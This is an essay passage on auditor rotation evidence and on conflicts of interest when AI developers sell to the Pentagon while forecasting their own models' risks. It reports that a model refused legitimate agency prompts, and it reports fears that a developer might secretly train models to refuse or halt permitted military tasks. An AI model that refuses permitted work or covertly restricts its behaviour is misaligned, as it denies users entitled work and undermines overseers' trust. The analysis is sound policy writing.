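| The company's search for a new firm | 1 to 14 percent of the first-year fee |
| The company's help in teaching the new firm | 11 to 39 percent of the first-year fee |

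Taking a normal year's audit as 1, the low and high totals are:

1.21 × (1 + 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.11) ≈ 1.43

1.39 × (1 + 0.11 + 0.14 + 0.39) ≈ 2.28

A company's total audit-related costs would therefore be 43 to 128 percent higher than normal in the year it changed firms. But GAO found that audit fees averaged only about 0.04 percent of operating costs at a selection of large companies. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in operating costs would pay about $4 million for a normal audit and an extra $1.7 million to $5.1 million in the year it changed firms. If it changed every ten years, the extra cost would average at most about $500,000 a year. Cost alone is a weak objection if rotation prevents even a few large frauds, though GAO could not tell whether it would.

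Andersen's collapse let GAO study companies that had changed auditors. In 2002, 204 of the Fortune 1000 companies changed audit firms, mostly to replace Andersen, up from 28 the year before. In 2001, 10.7 percent of the companies that changed auditors corrected errors or fraud in their accounts, compared with 2.5 percent of those that did not. In 2002, the figures were 3.9 percent and 1.2 percent.

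The higher rates came from just three companies in 2001 and eight in 2002, and GAO usually could not tell who had found the error, so they are only weak evidence that new auditors found mistakes their predecessors had missed. The timing can also mislead. WorldCom's fraud came to light within weeks of the company replacing Andersen with KPMG in the spring of 2002, but its own internal auditors uncovered it.

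GAO advised Congress to wait. It was fairly sure of the costs of firm rotation but unsure of the benefits, and it thought regulators needed several years' experience with the rest of the Act before they could judge whether firm rotation would add anything. It suggested that, in the meantime, audit committees consider a new firm when the relationship had lasted more than ten years, the auditor did a lot of other work for the company, or the company employed former members of the audit firm.

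### The American debate, 2011 to 2014

The PCAOB reopened the question in August 2011 with a concept release, a paper that asks for comments before a regulator proposes a rule. Its chairman, James Doty, pointed to "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor" (PCAOB, 2011) and argued that a term limit might reduce the pressure on auditors to protect long relationships at investors' expense. The board asked whether a limit should apply only to relationships of more than ten years, or only to the largest companies.

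The board was considering term limits for audit firms, but its own records gave Doty little support. Mondaq's *PCAOB Issues Concept Release Soliciting Comments on Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* reports that a preliminary analysis showed no correlation between how long a firm had audited a client and how many problems inspectors found. The analysis could have missed a real effect because inspectors choose mostly risky audits.

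Companies, audit committees and accounting firms opposed mandatory firm rotation in large numbers. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, counted 684 comment letters and found none that wholeheartedly supported it. Such letters are a poor guide to the public interest, since companies and their auditors have much more reason to write than ordinary shareholders do. Share prices are a somewhat better guide to what investors thought. In *Investor Reaction to the Prospect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* (2017), Lauren Reid and Joseph Carcello found that prices fell on days when events made rotation more likely and rose when it became less likely. Investors may have been thinking mainly of the cost, but they don't seem to have expected rotation to protect them much.

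In July 2013 the House of Representatives considered a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The Congressional Record's *Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act* (2013) shows support from both parties. Representative Gregory Meeks argued that many companies had at best one or two credible firms to switch to, and that partner rotation already stopped one person from controlling an audit for too long. Representative Maxine Waters also supported the ban but was uneasy about punishing a regulator for asking a question. She won an amendment requiring GAO to update its 2003 study.

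The House passed the bill by 321 votes to 62, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2013). It then stalled in the Senate Banking Committee and never became law, according to LegiScan's *Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act*, so its order for a new study never took effect. In 2012, Congress had already exempted newly listed "emerging growth companies" from any future rotation rule, but the PCAOB could still require rotation at other companies.

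It did not use that power. On February 5, 2014, Doty told the SEC that the board had no "active project or work going on" to limit auditors' terms, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won’t push on audit rotation*. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project* reported that the board had also dropped compulsory re-tendering.

### Europe's ten-year limit

The European Union went the other way. The same regulation that caps an auditor's non-audit fees limits how long a firm may audit a listed company, bank or insurer. It took effect in June 2016, and Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* reproduces the rules:

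- A firm may serve for at most ten years, and a member state can set a shorter limit.
- A member state can allow up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender when the original term ends, or 24 if the company then hires two firms to audit it jointly.
- A firm that reaches its limit must stay away for four years.
- The main partners must change after seven years and stay away for three.

The company's shareholders must approve an extension. In exceptional cases, a regulator can grant two more years.

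Accountancy Europe (2022), which represents the profession, counted 18 European countries that let companies extend the ten-year limit after a tender, 15 of them by another ten years. In those 15, companies have to hold a tender after ten years but need not change firms until 20. A strict ten-year limit would have removed Andersen from Enron in about 1995, before Chewco and the Raptors, but a 20-year limit would have let it stay until about 2005.

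The EU also phased the rule in slowly so that companies would not all change auditors at once. Audit firms that had served a client for at least 20 years by 2014 could not renew after June 2020. For those that had served between 11 and 19 years, the date was June 2023, according to the transitional rules on Better Regulation. Many of the first forced changes are therefore recent, and Florio found no cross-country study of the EU rule in operation among work published up to 2022.

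Early evidence from single countries is mixed. The Netherlands introduced firm rotation at about the same time as the EU, and errors there were more likely in first-year audits. The first-year discounts that auditors offered large, prestigious clients may have made the problem worse. Even so, the rule had wide support by then, including from many auditors.

European lawmakers also hoped to reduce the Big Four's dominance of the market. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* explains why this could fail. More frequent changes of auditor give smaller firms more chances to bid, but large firms can better afford to keep bidding. All the studies Florio reviewed on this question had findings unfavorable to rotation, but none came from a country where the rule was already in force, so their findings are effectively forecasts.

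### Italy and South Korea

Italy has required firm rotation since 1975. Auditors traditionally served three-year terms and could be renewed twice, for nine years in all. This makes Italy a good place to test whether auditors become stricter when they can no longer be renewed. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016), Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found that Italian auditors were more conservative in the third term than in the first two.

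The pattern could also have arisen because the auditors knew their clients best by then. But if learning a client takes two or three years, as GAO's respondents said, most of the improvement from learning should have appeared by the second term. The timing therefore slightly favors the incentive explanation.

*Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), by Cameran, Jere Francis and two colleagues, is more critical. It uses private data on hours and fees from Big Four firms in Italy. A new firm spent 17 percent more hours than normal in its first year and charged 16 percent less, but later more than recovered the discount through higher fees. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years than afterwards. However, the old firms did not slack off in their last year, contrary to what GAO's respondents had feared.

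South Korea required firm rotation from 2006 to 2010, with a limit of six years. Studies disagree about how the rule affected audit quality. Florio reports that studies found weaker audits under the rule and better ones after the government dropped it. But in *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees* (2014), Soo Young Kwon, Youngdeok Lim and Roger Simnett found no significant change in quality when companies had to switch auditors, although audit fees and hours rose across the market.

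South Korea has applied a more drastic rule since 2020. After choosing their own auditor for six years, many listed companies must accept one that the government assigns for the next three. They still pay the auditor, but they can't choose a lenient one.

People's expectations of rotation can also be wrong. When South Africa announced in 2017 that firm rotation would begin in 2023, experienced auditors and finance chiefs predicted high costs. Florio describes later interviews in which audit committee chairs whose companies had switched early said the new auditor's perspective was more useful than they had expected, and the loss of the old firm's knowledge less harmful. Their companies had switched voluntarily, so these chairs may have been keener on rotation to begin with, and a court struck down the rule in 2023. Still, their experience is a reason for caution about GAO's survey, which mostly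 recorded people's expectations.

### Do audits get worse with time?

American researchers have had no mandatory firm rotation to study, so many have compared audits by new and long-standing firms. In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (2002), Van Johnson, Inder Khurana and Kenneth Reynolds found lower-quality accounts when the auditor had served only two or three years, and no decline when it had served nine or more. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years, but saw no sign that it became more likely with long service.

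Opponents of rotation often cite these results, which do count against the idea that auditors become steadily more lenient but are weaker evidence about the effects of requiring rotation. Companies that change auditors by choice are often in trouble or have quarreled with the old firm, so their accounts may be riskier whoever audits them. A company that changes because its auditor has reached a ten-year limit may have neither problem. Of the 80 studies in Florio's review that dealt only with firm rotation, 52 came from countries that had never required it.

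A stronger objection is that companies have few alternatives. In 2003, 94 percent of audit committee chairs at companies with a Big Four auditor said they would not realistically consider a firm outside the Big Four. The consulting ban already narrows their choice, and firm rotation would also rule out the current auditor. Joseph Gerakos and Chad Syverson estimated in *Competition in the Audit Market* (2015) that a ten-year limit would cost US companies about $2.7 billion by forcing them away from the firms they preferred, and a four-year limit nearly $5 billion. But a company may prefer its auditor because the auditor is easy to deal with, and investors would not consider it a loss if that auditor were replaced. Rotation would be similarly difficult in any field with few qualified auditors. This matters for AI because *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) includes rotation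 requirements in its discussion of auditor independence.

### Does a new partner help?

American partner rotation was hard to study because audit firms did not have to name the partner in charge until 2017. Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential PCAOB data for *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. According to CPA Practice Advisor, their sample included 3,300 clients of the six largest firms, with 2,385 required partner changes between 2008 and 2014.

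Gipper, Hail and Leuz found, on average, no decline in audit quality during a partner's five years and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved the audit. Audit hours rose and fees fell after a change of partner, then both gradually reversed. Firms had the next partner shadow the old one before the handover, which probably prevents mistakes but also gives the new partner time to absorb the old one's views. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), they found that changing the whole firm, or changing the partner early, was more disruptive than a scheduled change of partner.

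These results don't show that the five-year limit is useless. Every partner in the sample worked under it, so the study can't show what would happen if partners stayed for 15 years.

Some other researchers found a benefit. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found that Chinese auditors made more corrections to companies' draft accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. This evidence is unusually direct, because most researchers see only the finished accounts. Departing partners seem to have worked harder because they knew a colleague would soon look through their files. In *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2017), Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans found that American companies discovered more past errors after a change of partner, but new errors did not become less common.

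### How far the evidence goes

Florio's review covers 128 studies of partner and firm rotation published between 2000 and 2022. Of these, 43 were favorable to rotation, 41 unfavorable, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, but poor studies don't fully explain the split. Results on firm rotation were more favorable in countries that had required it, except in South Korea and Indonesia. That could mean rotation works better than outsiders expect, or that countries keep the rule where it suits them.

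The evidence is enough to reject the strongest claims on both sides. Long service does not reliably ruin audits, and required changes of firm have not caused a wave of audit failures in Italy. A new firm does need extra time, which costs money. Partner rotation is cheap and sometimes exposes old errors, so it is easy to defend even if its average benefit is small. The case for firm rotation depends on whether auditors resist their clients more near the end of a term, and the best support for that comes from one country.

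Rotation also works poorly if the client can choose another auditor who will go along with it. Under the old system in Gujarat, plants picked and paid their own auditors, and false readings were widespread even though each firm could audit a plant for only three years.

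## How AI developers sell to the military and assess their own models

Enron bought advice from Andersen and also relied on it as its auditor. The US military buys models and advice from AI developers, and in its contracts it also asks them to forecast the risks of their own technology.

### The July 2025 agreements

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The public knew little about the terms until September 2026, when The Intercept reported the main ones in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The news site had sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain more than 400 pages of contract documents, though the government had blacked out much of the text.

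The companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis for tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks.

All four agreements also provide for an exchange of information:

| What the Pentagon may share | What the developers provide |
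|---|---|
| Datasets for testing models on military tasks | Access to their best language models |
| Briefings on missions and threats, to guide the development of the technology | Briefings on how well their models perform and what later ones may do |
| Its plans for adopting AI | Comments on those plans |

Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on using it responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which people play through an imagined crisis. A military that doesn't know what the models can do needs some of this help. But the developers are advising a customer on how much to rely on their own products, and they have little reason to recommend buying less.

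The contracts also provide for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", on the grounds that the developers are good at predicting the dangers of future models. The stated aim is to help the Pentagon avoid surprises. When Anthropic announced its agreement, it listed its "advanced risk forecasting capabilities" among its contributions.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She thinks the companies have based their forecasts on little evidence and dwell on risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. Her complaint is partly that developers exaggerate, whereas people usually fear that a captured auditor will play problems down. A developer could do both by overstating what rival countries' AI will do and understating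 the faults of its own. The Pentagon has a strong interest in accurate forecasts of failures that would hurt its own troops, but less reason to press for unwelcome forecasts about what its new power might do to others.

### OpenAI's engineers and the clause on refusals

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI amended its agreement so that the Pentagon could use its models on classified networks. The amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and help staff install and use the system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run American military operations in a particular region or field.

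OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement forbids using its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. The amendment has a section on "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it, so outsiders can't tell how anyone enforces these limits. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. That may mean little, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified work.

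*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of the contract with another disputed clause, calling for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final agreement omits it. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the clause.

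The large customer that asked for fewer refusals may have had a legitimate reason. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic treated this as a fault and worked to fix it. A model that refuses to discuss explosives is similarly unhelpful to a bomb disposal unit. But refusals are also one of the safeguards that developers cite when they argue that a capable model is safe to release.

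### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was an early and willing supplier to the military. In February 2026 it said it was the first developer of advanced models to put them on the government's classified networks, where officials used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. It had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its commercial ones, and by January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But these limits existed only in the terms, since Anthropic could not enforce them through the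 software, see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not foresee what AI makes possible in the second. In an email to the Pentagon he wrote that the proposed limits "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave". The refusal therefore rested partly on the company's values and partly on its assessment of its own model.

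Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models without the restrictions.

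Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter, which arrived on March 4, was much narrower. According to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

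The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the challenges went to two courts, which reached opposite results:

- **August 27, 2026.** Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under a 2010 procurement law, along with the president's ban and Hegseth's wider order. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. As MeriTalk reported, she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.
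- **September 25, 2026.** A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

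The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. On November 20, while the request was pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

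The appeals court's worry is hard to reconcile with the facts before Judge Lin, since Anthropic could not switch off a model in use. But it could train a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it, and the government argued that it might do so secretly. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, which should catch some hidden refusals but perhaps not all.

The government's conduct also makes it hard to believe that it saw Anthropic as a saboteur. On March 4, the day the letter arrived, the Pentagon official running the negotiations wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". In April, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited.

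Meanwhile, the Pentagon quickly agreed terms for classified work with Google, OpenAI and xAI. By September 10 it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models and expected to finish that month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the official in charge, said that relying on a single company's model had been a mistake and that troops preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT.

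Any customer may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and an elected government has good reason not to let a company decide how it fights. But the Pentagon went well beyond ending a contract when it tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers. A developer considering a similar restriction now knows that it might lose other customers too.

It is less clear which restrictions bring punishment. OpenAI's stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons look much like the two that Anthropic would not give up, but the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's deal on the day it blacklisted Anthropic. The wording may differ in ways that matter. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he later apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

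### How much the money matters

The Pentagon agreement was small next to Anthropic's other sales. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Fortune reported from its amended securities filing in November. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, that would have come to $25 million a quarter:

$25 million ÷ $17,000 million ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.15 percent

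Enron's share of Andersen's revenue was about four times as large. The agreement was a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it, because quarterly revenue was then around $1.4 billion and $25 million would have been about 1.8 percent of that.

The $200 million ceiling leaves out other military sales, many of which go through partners such as the software company Palantir. In March 2026 Anthropic's executives gave the court broader estimates, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists:

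| What was at stake | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million |
| Yearly revenue expected from the whole public sector in 2026 | More than $500 million |
| 2026 revenue at risk across the entire business | Several billion dollars |

Anthropic was asking for an emergency order at the time, so it had reason to stress its losses. Even so, $500 million would be well under 1 percent of yearly revenue at the third-quarter pace.

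Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports from the securities filing that no single customer provided more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That rules out heavy dependence on any one buyer, but the limit is loose because sales through partners may count under the partner's name. The period also includes months when the Pentagon was moving its work away from Anthropic.

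Expected future sales may influence a developer more than current sales. Anthropic's head of public-sector sales expected his business to reach several billion dollars a year within five years. Unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting blacklisting would cost the company tens of billions in direct and indirect contracts. The insiders may be guessing, but a company would have to consider such estimates when deciding whether to antagonize the Pentagon.

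The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic also affected customers outside defense. More than 100 businesses contacted the company with worries about it. One financial technology company cut a $10 million contract in half, and negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions ran into trouble. A limit based on one client's share of fees, like the 15 percent threshold in the accountants' ethics code, would not capture this pressure.

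Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite all this. It also says it gave up several hundred million dollars by refusing to sell to firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. So the prospect of revenue does not always decide what a developer does. But these were public refusals by senior executives, which are weak evidence of how the same pressure might affect a technical judgment that nobody outside the company sees.

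### What the safety frameworks cover

Each of the four developers has published a safety framework. In their versions from 2025 and early 2026, they concentrate on a fairly similar set of dangers:

| Developer | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that does AI research |
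| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI that does AI research, models that resist control |
| xAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of control |

None of these frameworks sets a threshold for conventional weapons or for military uplift in general, so a developer can follow its framework exactly without ever assessing how much its model would help an air force choose targets.

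There are some sensible reasons for this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its main categories for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be measurable and substantially new. A model that could teach a lone terrorist to make a pathogen fits these criteria well, but they are harder to apply to a model that helps an army plan faster, because the army could already kill thousands of people and the model's contribution is hard to isolate.

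The tests also focus on terrorists and criminals. To measure biological risk, a developer may give one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, then compare their plans for making a dangerous agent. A comparable military test would have two groups of staff officers plan the same operation, one with the model and one without. It would be expensive, and the most realistic versions would need classified information.

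The frameworks and military work overlap most clearly on cyberattacks. Safety testers treat a model's skill at breaking into computers as a danger, while Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. This is consistent if the company trusts the Pentagon more than it trusts criminals. But a high score on a test of this skill could both lead to tighter safeguards for the public and make the model more attractive to the military.

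Developers deal with conventional weapons mostly through usage policies, which set out what customers may do. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until early 2024, and Google dropped a similar pledge on weapons and surveillance the following year. A developer can forbid a use without anyone having measured how dangerous it is.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The company's leaders then decide, overseen by a committee of the board. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Google leaves the decision to internal governance bodies. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, have reviewed some of Anthropic's assessments, but the company still makes the final judgment. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who make the final safety decisions are also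 responsible for the company's revenue.

The Pentagon assesses AI models itself before it uses them. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. The tests are a check on the seller, but they mainly help the buyer learn whether the model is secure and works as intended.

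After that, the developer may learn very little. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the military had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. An auditor can return to a client's books the next year, but Anthropic has no similar way to check its forecasts against what happened.

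The US government also tests AI models outside the Pentagon, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. Under voluntary agreements signed in August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic give CAISI access to major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 its testers helped OpenAI find and fix security holes that could have let an attacker take over ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that acts on a user's behalf.

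CAISI doesn't sell models, so it doesn't have the developers' conflict of interest. But its priorities are close to those of the safety frameworks, and the agreements don't let it stop a release. It also answers to the same president as the Pentagon. After Trump's order, several offices of the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's products from their systems. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had worked with Anthropic on testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge, sent the company stop-work orders. These events show that a dispute over military terms can spread to the agencies that test models, though they don't prove that safety testing suffered.

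### What Anthropic must have audited

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual structure intended to protect the company's safety mission. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The trust could make directors less eager for a defense contract, but its main power is to elect directors, and Anthropic's staff still assess the company's models.

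*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts about 94 pages of risks in the filing, which runs to roughly 300. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It says its models now do a growing share of its safety research, and that it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. It also warns that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule.

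US securities law requires an independent audit of the financial statements in such a filing, but not of the capability assessments behind the warnings. Investors can still sue if the company misleads them about something important.

AI-specific laws go a little further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it does not require an independent audit. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, an exclusion that would cover most of what the Pentagon does with a model.

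The European Union comes closer to requiring an outside check. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for independent evaluators to test the riskiest models. A developer can skip the independent testing if it searches and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The code's list of dangers resembles Google's and leaves out conventional weapons. The Act exempts AI systems used only for military purposes.

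## Whether the comparison with auditors holds

Neither American nor European law requires anyone outside an AI developer to check its judgment of military risk. The argument for filling that gap with rules modeled on auditor independence has four premises:

1. A developer that sells military capability and also judges military risk has a conflict of interest like Andersen's.
2. Such conflicts distort the judgment even of honest people.
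3. Separating the conflicting roles made audits better.
4. The differences between auditing accounts and assessing AI models do not defeat the lesson.

If all four premises are true, whoever judges a model's military risk should not also profit from selling it to the military. But the first premise needs changing, because a developer that assesses its own model is not an outside auditor, as Andersen was.

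### Who plays Andersen's part?

| Role | Enron's accounts | A developer's assessment of its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | Enron's managers | The developer's staff |
| Auditor | Andersen | Usually nobody for military risk, though outside evaluators check some other dangers |
| Payer of the auditor | Enron | Developers, charities or taxpayers, where there is an evaluator |
| Overseer | Enron's audit committee, the profession and the SEC | The developer's own board |
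| Those who rely on the judgment | Investors and lenders | The military, other customers, investors and the public |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats a developer's system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks, as the counterpart of a company's financial statements. Developers write their own system cards, just as Enron's management wrote its financial statements, but often no outside auditor checks the cards as Andersen was supposed to check Enron's statements.

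After Enron, Congress still let managers prepare their own companies' accounts, and no one suggested that Enron should stop selling gas because it also reported its own profits. Congress had required public companies to have outside audits since the 1930s, and it banned auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audited only in 2002. The precedent therefore supports first having someone outside the developer check its assessment, and only then barring the checker from selling certain other things to the developer. It gives little direct support to the separate proposal to stop developers from selling to militaries.

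One could reply that a developer does more than prepare a report, because its own assessment usually settles whether it releases the model. The aircraft maker Boeing is a closer precedent for that. Brundage and colleagues recount that the US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96 percent of the parts of the 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then limited how far manufacturers could certify their own safety-critical systems, but it did not restrict whom Boeing could sell to. The case is a good reason not to leave the final decision to the developer, but it supports outside checks rather than a ban on sales.

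The military's position also differs from that of Andersen's client. Andersen sold consulting to Enron while auditing it, so a harsh opinion would have angered the company paying for both services. An AI developer judges its own product and sells it to a third party, the Pentagon, which has no obvious reason to resent a report that a model would be dangerous to an enemy.

The Pentagon may resent what a developer does in response to the danger, such as training the model to refuse some tasks. It asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refused. In the September 2026 appeals court ruling against Anthropic, Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the Pentagon thought its contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A developer that wants to keep such a customer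 has a reason to avoid findings that would oblige it to restrict the model. This pressure is less direct than the pressure on Andersen, but it could still affect the assessment.

The first premise is therefore true only if amended. An outside evaluator paid by the developer has the same conflict Andersen had, but the developer itself has the conflict of a manager reporting on his own business, made worse by a customer that dislikes restrictions.

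### Does a small share of revenue matter?

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement brought in a tiny share of its revenue, but even a small account can influence someone with a stake in it. Enron's fees were trivial to Andersen as a whole, but not to the partner who signed the audit opinion. A developer's testers may have no stake in sales to the government. If so, senior executives have to weigh test results against those sales, and the Pentagon may be a minor account to them. They probably have more reason to fear being blacklisted than losing the contract.

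In the valuation experiments, though, even volunteers paid a flat fee favored their own side. If developers' staff behave similarly, a small contract could be enough to bias them, and they could be biased even without one, because they built the model, want to release it, and in many cases own shares in the company. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. A developer with no military customers would face that pressure too. The evidence on bias is therefore a stronger reason for an outside check than for ending defense sales, since most of the bias would probably remain after the sales ended.

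Revenue shares matter more for outside evaluators, which are small and have few possible clients. Suppose an evaluator earns all its income from several developers that pay it equally:

each developer's share = 1 ÷ number of developers

An evaluator with five clients that pay equal fees gets 20 percent of its income from each. It needs at least seven to get below the accountants' 15 percent threshold, and there may not be seven leading developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold might have to be higher for AI, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of client. An evaluator that refused developers' money would still depend on them for access to their next models, which they could withhold.

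Developers may also have reason to exaggerate what a model can do. A seller wants the military to think its model is very useful and the public to think it is not very dangerous, but the same military uplift can make a model both useful and dangerous. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested. In 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets combining AI with augmented reality, and the work produced no effective prototype. A developer could tell the Pentagon that its model makes planners ten times faster, and tell everyone else that it adds little to what armies can already do. An outside checker who saw both statements could catch the contradiction even without an agreed way to measure uplift.

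### Did separating the roles improve audits?

The evidence that separating auditing from consulting worked is weaker than people often assume. Studies of consulting fees disagree, and the ban arrived together with several other reforms. The evidence that inspection worked is stronger, but Brundage and colleagues note that auditors still depended on their clients after 2002 and that inspectors have repeatedly criticized them for ticking boxes.

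Supporters of separation can cite the Gujarat trial, although it changed more than who chose and paid the auditors. It separated the auditor from the factory but did not restrict who could buy the factory's cloth. The trial is therefore good evidence for an independent checker, but it has no bearing on who a developer's customers should be.

Supporters can also argue that a less burdensome rule needs less proof. The consulting ban cost audit firms some sales, but their clients could buy the same services elsewhere. Barring an evaluator from advising the developers it evaluates would also be a fairly small burden, although Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at specialist evaluation bodies.

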